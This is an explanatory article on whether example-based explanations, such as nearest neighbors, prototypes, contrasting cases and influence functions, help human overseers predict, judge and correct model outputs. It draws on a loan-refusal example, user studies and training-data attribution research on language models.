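# Do example-based explanations help human overseers predict and correct model behavior?

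## What overseers need to do, and what explanations they are given

An example-based explanation shows a person past cases, usually from the model's training data, to explain the model's output on a new case. For instance, when a bank's model recommends refusing a loan, the loan officer might see two earlier applicants with similar files and what happened to their loans. Feature-based explanations are more common. They score or highlight the parts of the input that affected the output, such as the applicant's debts or length of credit history. Designers offer both kinds to overseers, the people who must judge, approve, override or correct a model's outputs.

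*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary to reduce its risks. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU authority, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that merely adding a human to automated decisions, such as credit approvals, is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes. Overseers also need a way to tell good outputs from bad ones, and explanations may provide one.

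### One refusal, shown three ways

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a demonstration that uses credit records from the scoring company FICO. A model predicts that an applicant, Robert, will default, and a loan officer makes the final decision.

In the simplest display, the officer sees only the prediction. She can follow it, or reject it based on Robert's file and her own experience, but she cannot tell which items in the file affected the prediction.

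A feature-based display adds a score for each feature. With invented numbers, it might show that the model's average estimated chance of default across applicants is 50 percent. Robert's recent credit inquiry adds 20 points, his short credit history adds 12, and his clean payment record subtracts 7, for a total of 75 percent.

An example-based display puts past applicants next to him. The demonstration shows three, and these are the two most similar:

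| | Robert | James | Danielle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | not yet known | defaulted | defaulted |
| Similarity to Robert (0 to 1) | – | 0.690 | 0.114 |
| Months since oldest account opened | 82 | 95 | 166 |
| Accounts never delinquent (percent) | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Months since last credit inquiry | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instalment debt still owed (percent) | 11 | 89 | 0 |

The officer in the demonstration notices that all the customers in the table had a credit inquiry within the past month, and refuses Robert for the time being. Another officer could read the same table differently. Danielle is barely similar to Robert, and James still owed most of his instalment debt, while Robert has nearly paid his off. Judging whether that difference matters takes knowledge of lending that the table doesn't provide. Everyone in the table defaulted because the method looks for past customers whose repayment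 record matches the model's prediction, so customers like Robert who repaid never appear. Other ways of selecting examples would show the officer different customers.

The model here is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes ("will repay", "will default"). A learning algorithm fitted it to training data, a collection of past cases, each with a recorded answer. That answer is the case's ground-truth label, as opposed to the label the model gives it. James's ground-truth label is "defaulted", while Robert does not have one yet.

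Three feature-based methods recur in the research. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of an input and fits a weighted sum to the results, with the copies nearest the original counting most. For a diagnosis of flu, it might list sneezing and headache as evidence for and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each feature a value φ such that the model's output is f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M. Here φ₀ is the model's average output, and each other φ is the change in output from learning that feature's value, averaged over every order in which the features could be learned. Robert's invented scores have this form. A saliency map, as described in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), highlights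 the areas of an image that count towards a given class.

### Four tasks

The officer wants to know what to do about Robert, while the bank's developers want to know whether the model goes wrong on whole groups of applicants and, if so, how to change it. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, where someone halts or overrides single outputs, from systemic oversight, where someone retrains or redesigns the system. For judging explanations, it helps to divide oversight further, into four tasks.

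One task is predicting the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two tests of this. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output on a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person knows an input and its output and reasons about edits, such as whether the model would still refuse Robert if his last inquiry were six months old. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, people say what must change to reach a desired output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead supplied the edit and asked for the new output, which is easier to run at scale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation with language models to compare feature scores put into words with the reasons a model writes for its own outputs.

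Deciding whether to follow an output differs from predicting one, because the overseer can already see the output. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is called overreliance.

The remaining two tasks concern the model as a whole. An overseer may look for a systematic fault, meaning errors that recur for a shared reason, and then try to repair the model so that those errors stop.

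An explanation that helps with one of these tasks may not help with the others. Suppose the loan model refuses everyone with a credit inquiry in the past month. An officer who has worked this out can predict every refusal correctly and still not know whether Robert would repay. Her colleague hasn't noticed the rule, but he knows that Robert's inquiries all came from shopping around for a single car loan. He may be right to override the model, but he can't predict its next output any better than before. Now suppose that one branch's software logs the bank's own checks as credit inquiries. The colleague might correct a dozen refusals from that branch one at a time without noticing their common cause.

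Finding a fault does not fix it either. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, with 94 percent accuracy on messages held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. It was a spurious signal, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Removing the headers does not solve the problem, because a classifier trained on the remaining text relies on the names of people who posted a lot, which would be no use on messages from anywhere else.

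When deciding whether to follow or override a model, an overseer can notice an error and still not act on it. *EduPanel* (2026), which tests an AI judge of teaching videos, therefore measures both whether experts disagree with errors that the researchers planted and whether the experts change their own ratings.

Prediction is the easiest of the four to test, so researchers have often used it as a proxy for the others. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, object that a prediction test forces people to study the explanation. But an officer with a queue of applications can ignore it. At best, then, the test measures what people can learn from an explanation when they pay attention to it.

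### What the model decides, what is right, and where they differ

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes these tasks using the same three functions. For an input X, g(X) is the model's decision, f(X) is the right decision, and z(X) is the model's error, which equals 1 where f(X) and g(X) differ and 0 where they agree. In Robert's case, g(X) is "will default", f(X) is whether he would in fact default, and z(X) is whether the model is wrong about him, which the officer wants to know. Predicting the model's output requires knowing g. Deciding whether to follow that output requires knowing z for one case, and finding a systematic fault requires knowing the pattern of z over many cases. Repairing the model means changing g so that z equals 1 less often.

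How hard this is depends on whether people already know f. Chen and colleagues call a task *emulation* when the model imitates human judgment, such as recognizing objects in photographs. An overseer who sees the photograph and the output can spot an error immediately, without an explanation. In *discovery* tasks, such as lending or predicting who will reoffend, people do not reliably know the right answer themselves.

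For discovery tasks, Chen and colleagues prove that once a person has seen the model's output, an explanation computed from the model alone can add nothing to what she knows about the right answer or the model's error, unless she brings some knowledge of the task. Suppose the same model is used in two worlds, one where applicants like Robert repay and another where they default. An explanation computed from the model is identical in both, so the officer cannot use it to work out which world she is in. Chen and colleagues give the example of an alien who sorts texts by topic without understanding any human language. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that this model associates that string of symbols with sports, but not whether the association is correct.

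An explanation can help a person who has task knowledge. She may know that a feature should not count at all (race, in predicting reoffending), or that it should count in the opposite direction. The explanation lets her use that knowledge to question the output. The theorem concerns only a single new case and assumes that the model's output is its best guess. It bounds the information available to a person who reasons well, and real people may do worse.

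Past cases may have an advantage here, depending on what the display includes. James's default is a fact about James, not something computed from the model. In the world where applicants like Robert repay, more of the people who resemble him would have repaid, so a representative sample of them with their ground-truth labels would look different in the two worlds. Such a display therefore falls outside the theorem's premise. The gain may still be modest, since the model learned from those same outcomes and its prediction already reflects much of the information in them. The display in the demonstration loses this advantage because it includes only people whose outcome matches the prediction, so the officer sees defaulters in both worlds. Chen and colleagues recommend deliberately including information about right answers and errors in explanations, for instance by reporting how often the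 model is correct when it relies on a particular feature.

### What a fair comparison needs

To learn whether similar past applicants help officers more than feature scores do, or help at all, a researcher needs a group that sees no explanation. Buçinca and colleagues used two such groups in a study where people judged whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given percentage. One group worked without AI, and the other saw a simulated AI's recommendation with no explanation. Without the second group, any benefit of the recommendation would be mistaken for a benefit of the explanation.

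Examples complicate the control, because a person who sees more cases may simply learn more about the task. In Hase and Bansal's forward test everyone first studies 16 cases with their labels and the model's outputs, then predicts the output for new ones. Participants next return to the same 16 cases, now with explanations attached, and predict again. The cases stay constant, so what changes is the explanation. (Practice changes too, and a further group that studied the bare cases twice would take care of that.)

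In a prediction test, the explained cases must also be different from the test cases. A LIME explanation usually displays the model's estimated probability, so explaining a test case gives away the model's prediction. A test of reliance cannot follow this rule, because an officer deciding on Robert would naturally have the explanation of Robert's case in front of her. In that test, the correct answer must stay hidden instead.

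The sample also has to contain enough model errors. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, someone who knows the task well and nothing about the model can predict 90 percent of its outputs by giving the right answer. Hase and Bansal therefore balance their cases by whether the model was correct. They also require people to answer every case, because otherwise people could skip the inputs an explanation doesn't apply to, and an explanation that applies to only a few inputs would look better than it is.

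When a reliance test contains few model errors, people who follow the model blindly score well. The simulated AI in the food experiment was wrong on 6 of 24 plates, so a participant who always agreed with it would score 75 percent. Counting only the errors caught is no better, since someone who rejects every output catches them all. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the overseer's job as signal detection, the framework psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. It scores both the errors caught and the false alarms on correct outputs, and so separates the ability to spot errors from a general readiness to object. But when a test plants a mistake in every fourth case, participants may become more watchful than they would be at a bank where mistakes are rare.

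Many studies also ask participants how helpful they found the explanation. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) surveys 97 user studies and separates subjective understanding, which people report, from objective understanding, which a test such as forward simulation measures. Self-reports are a poor substitute for tests. An officer who wrongly refused Robert because he looked so much like James does not know that she made a mistake, and she may well rate the explanation highly because it made the decision feel clear. She may also give a lower rating to an explanation that makes her stop and compare two files, because that is more tiring than approving the refusal without checking. Higher trust ratings are an improvement only when the model deserves the trust.

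The same distinction matters for newer systems. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tests how well people can check the work of an AI agent that operates a computer, and records both their final accuracy and their reported confidence. Ratings are still useful because, as Buçinca and colleagues point out, they may predict whether people will look at an explanation when they don't have to.

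## Kinds of explanatory examples and how they are chosen

The bank filled Robert's table with defaulters, but it could have used a different rule to choose examples. It could show the officer the past applicants most like Robert, whether or not they repaid (his nearest neighbors), or a few typical defaulters and repayers (prototypes). It could also show the most similar applicant whom the model would accept (a contrasting case), or the applicants who, if left out of the training data, would have changed Robert's score (influential examples). James might be chosen under one of these rules and not the others, and what the officer can infer from his file depends on which rule was used.

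### Nearest neighbors

A nearest neighbor is the training case most similar to the current input under a chosen measure of distance. The simplest measure is Euclidean distance, ‖x − x′‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two cases on each feature.

Even this depends on the choice of units. On the four items in Robert's table, James is about 79 units from him and Danielle about 85, so James is nearer. If the bank records the age of the oldest account in years instead of months, James is still 78 units away, but Danielle is only 14. Designers therefore rescale or weight the features, and the weights determine who counts as similar.

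Distance between inputs also depends only on the data, not on the model. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) notes that it gives the same neighbors for a trained model as for one with random parameters. To learn about the model, one can measure distance in its internal representation, the list of numbers a neural network computes from an input on the way to its output. Two applicants are close by this measure if the network turns their files into similar numbers, even when the files look quite different to a loan officer.

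Each layer of a network has its own representation, and designers usually find neighbors using the last one before the output. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, tested this choice on 1,000 images from each of two standard collections by comparing the network's output with the label of each image's nearest neighbor. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the two matched for 33 percent of images when distance was measured in the first layer and 88 percent when it was measured in the last. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, instead find neighbors at every layer and treat neighbor labels that conflict with the prediction as a sign that the training data gives the prediction little support.

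*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of methods that use real training cases, describes two remaining problems. Where data is sparse, even the nearest case may not be very similar, as with Danielle's similarity of 0.114. People also may not see why two cases count as similar. If they are shown two objects that are both red and round, they may think the color matters when the model is using the shape.

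They also consider it confusing to show a neighbor whose prediction differs from the one being explained. That is a fair objection if the purpose is to reassure someone about the output, but an officer deciding whether to override it may want to see such a neighbor.

### Prototypes

A prototype represents a class, so a designer can choose it before Robert applies. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, give a rule for picking prototypes from the training data. Draw a ball of fixed radius around every candidate. A good set of prototypes for a class has balls that contain as many members of that class as possible and as few members of other classes, and it uses few prototypes. Their procedure minimizes

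(cases left uncovered) + (times a case falls in a ball of the wrong class) + λ × (number of prototypes)

where λ is the cost of adding a prototype. They usually set it to 1/n for n training cases, so that it only breaks ties. An exact solution is impractical for large data sets, so one of their algorithms starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the one that improves the total most.

On 7,291 images of handwritten digits from US ZIP codes, the method chose sevens with and without a serif but avoided sevens that look like ones. The data contained about as many zeros as ones, but the method chose many more zeros because people write them in more ways.

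These prototypes summarize the ground-truth labels, so they would be the same whichever model the bank used. Running the procedure on the model's outputs instead would give typical cases that the model refuses, which is closer to what an overseer needs.

A designer can also build prototypes into the model. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ProtoPNet to identify 200 species of birds, with ten prototypes per species. Each prototype represents a small part of a bird, such as the head. The network compares each prototype with every patch of a new photograph and keeps the highest similarity score. It then adds up these scores with fixed weights to get a total for each species. For one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, a prototype of a clay-colored sparrow's head scored 3.954 and a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447.

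Training first adjusts the prototypes freely, then replaces each one with the nearest real patch from a training image of the same species, and finally refits the weights. The displayed patch is therefore part of the calculation that produced the output, unlike a neighbor looked up afterwards. But the network still measures similarity in its internal representation, so a person may misjudge why it treats the two bird heads as similar.

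Hase and Bansal adapted the idea to movie reviews and census records. Their version scores each class by its single most similar prototype, so the explanation needs only one example.

### Contrasting cases

A contrasting case is similar to the current input but has a different outcome. The usual choice is the nearest unlike neighbor, the closest training case that the model puts in another class. Poché and colleagues also describe a semi-factual, the most distant case that the model still puts in the same class. The officer might learn from a contrasting case that the model accepts someone just like Robert but with an older account, and from a semi-factual that it refuses even people whose accounts are twice as old.

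*Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) describes an app that predicts whether a driver is over the alcohol limit. The app predicts that an 80-kilogram man who drank six units in one hour on an empty stomach is over the limit. One possible contrast is a man who was under the limit and differed only in drinking over an hour and a half. Another is a woman who was also under the limit, but who drank six and a half units over three hours with a full meal. She differs from the driver in four ways, so he can't tell which of them mattered.

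Keane and Smyth count two cases from different classes as a good contrast if they differ in at most two features. They compared such pairs in 20 widely used data sets. In nearly every data set, fewer than 1 percent of the pairs qualified, and in the German credit data the share rounded to zero. Counting values within 1 percent of each other as equal raised the share only slightly. A case needs only one good contrast, though, so the share of cases that have one could be higher than the share of pairs that qualify.

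The common alternative is to create a contrasting example by altering the input until the output changes. Such an example can always be made to differ in few features, but it may describe a person who could not exist or involve an unrealistic change, such as an applicant earning a million dollars. Keane and Smyth's method is a compromise that finds a good contrasting pair elsewhere in the data and applies the same kind of change to the new case.

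A contrasting example can also differ from the original case in either the model's decision (g in the previous section's notation) or the actual outcome (f). The officer learns where the model draws the line if she sees a similar applicant it would accept, but she learns something about lending if she sees a similar applicant who repaid. If the display doesn't label the kind of contrast, she may mistake one for the other.

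### Influential examples

A training example is influential for an output if removing it and retraining the model would noticeably change that output. Training data attribution estimates how much each training example changed an output. A bank could measure James's influence on Robert's score directly by retraining the model without James and scoring Robert again, but doing this for each of its 10,000 past customers would require training 10,000 models.

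Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. Write z for a training example, meaning an input together with its label, and θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on z. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss over all n examples. Now let one example count slightly more than the rest, by an extra weight ε. The best parameters shift a little, and so does the loss on a test case z_test. The influence function is the rate at which that test loss changes as ε grows from zero:

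I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

It is easiest to read from the right:

- ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It lists how fast that loss would rise as each parameter increased, and it tends to be large when the model fits the example badly.
- H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how strongly the training data as a whole resists a change in the parameters. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the pull of one example into an actual movement of the parameters.
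- ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ is the gradient of the loss on the test case, laid out as a row (the ᵀ) so that the product is a single number. It turns the movement of the parameters into a change in the test loss.
- The minus sign is there because extra weight on z moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on z.

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z amounts to setting ε = −1/n. Retraining without z should therefore change the test loss by about −(1/n) × I(z, z_test). If this change is positive, z was helping.

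Robert has no ground-truth label yet, so the bank would calculate the loss against the model's own output. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) does this for text classifiers. Its scores are positive when removing the training example would make the model less confident in its prediction, and negative when removing it would make the model more confident.

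The derivation assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped loss and training that has reached the bottom of the bowl, which is rarely true of neural networks. Koh and Liang compared the estimates with the results of retraining and found that they matched closely for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For a small neural network whose training had not finished, the correlation between the two was 0.86 across the 100 images with the largest estimated influence.

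### Why similar and influential examples differ

A small calculation separates the two ideas. Take three data points, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (10, 5), and fit a line through the origin, y = θx, by least squares. The slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², or 55/105, which is about 0.52. At x = 2.1 the line predicts 1.10. Now remove one point at a time:

| Point removed | Distance from x = 2.1 | Prediction after refitting | Estimate from the influence function |
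|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1.10 | – |
| (1, 1) | 1.1 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| (2, 2) | 0.1 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| (10, 5) | 7.9 | 2.10 | 1.15 |

Removing the nearest neighbor, (2, 2), hardly changes the prediction. Removing the most distant point, (10, 5), nearly doubles it, because the other two points lie exactly on the line y = x and only (10, 5) lowered the slope. (2, 2) would therefore be the wrong point to show someone who asked why the prediction was as low as 1.10.

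The last column shows that the shortcut can greatly underestimate the effect of removing a point. Estimating the change in a prediction instead of a loss means replacing the test-loss gradient with the gradient of the prediction, which is 2.1 here. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for (10, 5) is 2.38 and H is 105/3 = 35. The estimated change in slope is (1/3) × 2.38/35, or about 0.023, which raises the prediction by about 0.05, while the true rise is 1.00. The formula assumes that H stays the same, but (10, 5) supplies 100 of the 105 in the sum of squares, so removing it eliminates almost all of H.

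The estimate still ranks (10, 5) first, though only narrowly. In a large data set, a single example seldom dominates like this, but a group of examples might, such as all the customers of one branch. Koh and Liang leave the effect of whole groups open because their method depends on the model changing little.

In image models too, the training examples most similar to a test image can differ from the most influential ones. Koh and Liang trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. The first compared images pixel by pixel. Training images that differed more from the test image had less influence on it, and nearby fish mostly helped it recognize a test fish. The second was a neural network, and some of the training images that helped it most were dogs that looked nothing like the test fish.

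Hanawa and colleagues consider it a minimum requirement that the top-ranked training example belong to the class the model predicted. A dog, for instance, would be an odd explanation for the answer "fish". Across their experiments on images, text and tables, the example with the highest influence score met this requirement only 37 percent of the time. A few unusual training examples with very large gradients ranked first for many different inputs. Comparing only the directions of the gradients raised the figure to 99.6 percent.

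That makes the explanations look more sensible, but they no longer estimate the effect of removing an example. The helpful dogs would fail Hanawa and colleagues' test, and so would (10, 5) if a designer insisted on showing nearby points. A designer may have to choose between an example that people find convincing and one that affected the output.

It is less clear whether neighbors in a network's internal representation affect the network's output. For each of 500 test images, Yadav and Chaudhuri removed between 1 and 20 nearest neighbors and retrained the network from scratch. The predicted label changed for about 1 percent of the digits and for 19 to 23 percent of the photographs, and removing more neighbors made no consistent difference. They did not compare this with removing random images, so the changes may come from retraining itself. For most of the photographs, the loss fell after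 the neighbors were removed, which would be surprising if the neighbors had been supporting the prediction.

### An example as a reason and an example as a sample

If the bank cites James's file as the reason Robert was refused, it is claiming that the file is connected to this particular output. If the claim is that James's file influenced the output, retraining the model without the file would test it. A claim of similarity requires only that the model represRobert's and James's files alike. In ProtoPNet, the connection is part of the calculation that produces the output.

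The bank could instead show the officer James's file and the model's output for it as a sample of how the model behaves. James's file then need not have affected Robert's score, or even have been in the training data. Hase and Bansal's forward simulation test opens with cases of this kind, which were held out from training and come without explanations. Participants have to work out the model's pattern from them.

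A sample must include the model's output for each case, which Robert's table doesn't give for any of the past customers. It should also be reasonably representative, since an officer who sees only typical refusals may expect the model to be more orderly than it is. Prototypes usually serve as a sample, while neighbors and influential examples usually serve as reasons for one output. Contrasting cases can serve either purpose, since one case can help explain the decision about Robert and a dozen would roughly show the boundary between acceptance and refusal.

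Confusing the two uses can mislead. An influential example may be unrepresentative of the model's normal behavior, like the outliers in Hanawa and colleagues' experiments. A sample may also help someone predict refusals without having caused any of them.

### What changes with language models

A loan model learns from past applicants, each with one label. It is less obvious what counts as a case for a language model, which learns from running text and produces text. Language models also train on far more data. The training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

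Influence may also be spread thinly over many documents. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, cites a finding by Blank and colleagues that sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, came from examples throughout a training set, so filtering out its sources would mean discarding much of the set. Other behaviors may have more concentrated sources. But where influence is this diffuse, no single document meets the definition of an influential example, because removing any one would change almost nothing.

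One response is to look for matching text instead. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a model's response with its entire training data in about four and a half seconds. The tool finds the longest passages in the response that occur word for word in the data and keeps those with the least common words. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, then ranks them by how many words they share with the whole conversation. When the model wrote that Seattle's Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool retrieved documents containing those words, often with a link to the original web page.

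This is useful for checking a fact, but it only finds overlapping text. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the documents as having caused the response, or even as evidence for it. If the same sentence appears on a hundred websites, the model might have learned it from any of them or from a paraphrase that the tool cannot match.

Small changes in wording can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts a match. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked.

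The matching text may also be in the wrong part of the response. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced a model's answers to moral questions and found 86 percent of the matched tokens in the model's reasoning and only about 1 percent in its decision. Decisions are short, which probably explains some of the gap. Still, an overseer who wants to know why the model reached a decision would mostly be reading sources for the phrases around it.

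Other attribution methods use gradients, as influence functions do, or distances in a representation, and their results can differ. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, representations from a separate model, or shared words. The study fine-tuned seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters on five data sets and used each method to score 1,000 documents for every combination of model and data set.

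Then they tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it passed 65 percent only when one method used shared words and the other used a separate model's representations. Schoenegger and Roth also read through examples and found that the word-based methods often relied on standard phrases in the prompts. Methods from the other families sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, though the two share neither topic nor meaning.

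Schoenegger and Roth measured agreement rather than accuracy, so their results do not show which family is right. If the developer had picked another method, the overseer would see a different list of "responsible" documents. Schoenegger and Roth also point out that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim.

Online reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because the model generates its own training cases. It produces responses, called rollouts, receives a reward for each, and updates its parameters before producing more. There is no fixed collection to search, and removing an early rollout would change the later ones.

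Nautiyal built BehaviorTrace, a test of attribution in this setting, by planting a behavior with a known cause. A short round of ordinary training on ten examples first taught a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to link the made-up word "QZXBT" to another, "frobnitz". Early in the reinforcement learning that followed, the model received extra reward for some of the responses in which it used "QZXBT". In a closely matched earlier setup, retraining confirmed that the rewarded rollouts caused the behavior. Removing them cut its rate by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other rollouts made no difference.

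The attribution methods did much worse. They picked out the responsible rollouts at more than four times the chance rate, but ranking training steps by gradient size, without any reference to the behavior, did about as well. The methods had found steps in which the model learned something, rather than the specific rollouts that taught it the word.

Scoring rollouts individually gave unstable results. Nautiyal corrected for the probability the model assigned to each response, because this probability alone predicted the behavior at least as well as the gradients did. After the correction, the main method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in three training runs with identical settings, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With newly generated responses from the second run's model, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which was no longer distinguishable from chance.

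These results concern one small model and one artificial word. Nautiyal found a more consistent signal in the gradient of the planted word's own tokens, which pointed in the expected direction in all three runs. In a long response, the few tokens that express a behavior contribute little to the total gradient, so attribution may work better on short passages than on whole responses. It is still unknown whether that would help with a behavior like sycophancy, which has no telltale word.

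## Predicting what the model will do

If an overseer learns anything about a model from past cases, she should predict its outputs better after seeing them. Researchers check this with the two tests introduced earlier. In forward simulation, she predicts the model's output for a new case. In counterfactual simulation, she knows the output for a case and predicts how it will change when the case is edited.

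### What an explanation adds to plain cases

Hase and Bansal ran both tests with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten came back for a second session with different data and a different kind of explanation. After exclusions, the study had 39 sessions and 2,166 responses. One neural network classified sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative, with 81 percent accuracy. Another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with 83 percent accuracy.

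The student saw one kind of explanation in each session. Besides LIME and prototypes, the study included Anchor, which gives a short condition, such as the presence of a certain word, that almost guarantees the output, and a "decision boundary" display, which edits the input step by step until the output flips. A composite display combined all four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 cases without explanations, predicted the model's output on new ones, studied the same 16 with explanations, and predicted again. The 16 or 32 new cases were the same both times, and students could not look back at the studied cases while predicting. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, its ground-truth label and the model's output, and predicted the output on an edited version of the input. They then did this again with an explanation of the original input in front of them. About half of the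 edits changed the output, so always answering "no change" would score around 50 percent.

Before students received the explanations, their average accuracy was 69.7 percent in the forward test and 63.1 percent in the counterfactual test. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed afterward. The last two columns regroup the same responses by type of data, and an asterisk marks changes significant at the 5 percent level.

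| Explanation | Forward test | Counterfactual test | Movie reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 | +1.0 | +11.3* |
| Anchor | +0.9 | +5.7 | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | −2.6 | +9.5* | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | −0.9 | +2.5 | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Composite | −2.1 | +7.4 | +3.8 | +0.3 |

These estimates are rough. The 95 percent interval for prototypes in the forward test runs from about −12 to +7 points, so the data do not rule out a useful gain or a serious loss. In the counterfactual test, the interval for prototypes runs from about +1 to +18 points. Chance alone would produce about one asterisk in twenty comparisons, and there are two.

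If the difference between the two tests is real, memory could explain it. In the counterfactual test, the prototype was shown next to the input. In the forward test, students had to apply what they remembered from 16 explained cases to new ones, which some said was hard. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) found a similar effect with feature-based explanations. People who learned a model's behavior through rules predicted its outputs better when the rules were on the screen than when they had to remember them, but there was no significant difference for people who learned through feature weights. Examples may be more like rules in this respect, since a past case has many details to remember, but the study did not include examples.

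One of Hase and Bansal's test items shows how a prototype can help. The model had rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and an edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and "has" with "looks". The prototype was another lukewarm review, calling a film not great but perfectly acceptable, and the display marked "but" and "funny" as the words that made the two reviews similar. The edit kept both words, so the model would probably still rate the review as positive. With the prototype or LIME, five of six responses were correct, up from three of six.

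On another item, the prototype was a review praising a director's handling of sappy material, and the display marked no words. It is hard to tell from this why the model treated the reviews as similar, and no explanation improved the students' predictions on that item.

Hase and Bansal's prototype display included up to six words with feature scores, so the gain of 9.5 points reflects both an example and a feature-based explanation. The prototypes also explained a network built to use them, whereas LIME and Anchor explained an ordinary one. Some of the difference between the methods could therefore come from one network being easier to predict.

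The students' starting accuracy was 69.7 percent, measured after they had studied 16 cases with the model's outputs. Such a sample of the model's behavior is itself an example-based explanation. Half of the test cases were model errors, so a student who knew only the right answers would have scored 50 percent. The students must have either learned something about the model from the 16 cases or guessed from general knowledge how such programs go wrong. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because it had no group that made predictions without studying any cases.

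The study therefore measures how much a prototype adds to a set of plain cases, not how much past cases help compared with nothing. The first question is arguably more practical, because an officer who has worked with a model for a month has already seen hundreds of its decisions. The study also raises the possibility that choosing which cases she reviews would help more than attaching explanations to them.

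Students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did", but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better with explanations they rated higher. For the census data, prototypes had the lowest average rating of all five displays. The composite had one of the highest ratings for both types of data but did not clearly help with either.

### People expect the model to answer as they would

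Someone who knows the task but not the model can fall back on assuming that the model will answer as she would. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, call this belief projection and test whether explanations can counter it. Their 631 online participants predicted which of two categories an image classifier would choose for each of 150 photographs, and received no feedback. The classifier was wrong on 100 of the photographs. A person who recognized every photograph and projected her own answers onto the classifier would predict all 50 of its correct outputs and none of its errors, an accuracy of 33 percent.

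Bayesian Teaching chooses examples by simulating what a learner would conclude from them. Each display contains four training images, two from each category. The probability of selecting a particular set is

P(examples | y\*, d\*) ∝ f_L(y\* | d\*, examples)

where d\* is the photograph, y\* is the label the classifier gave it, and f_L is the probability that a simulated learner would also choose y\* after seeing those examples. The simulated learner judges how well the photograph fits each pair of images:

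f_L = (fit with the pair from y\*) / (fit with the pair from y\* + fit with the other pair)

Suppose the classifier labels a photograph of a barn "flagpole". If the photograph fits a pair of flagpole images with a likelihood of 0.09 and a pair of barn images with a likelihood of 0.01 (invented numbers), f_L is 0.9, and these four images would probably lead the learner to say "flagpole" too. In the experiment, a set counted as helpful if f_L was above 0.8. Other participants saw "random" sets, with f_L spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of those sets would have steered the learner away from the classifier's answer.

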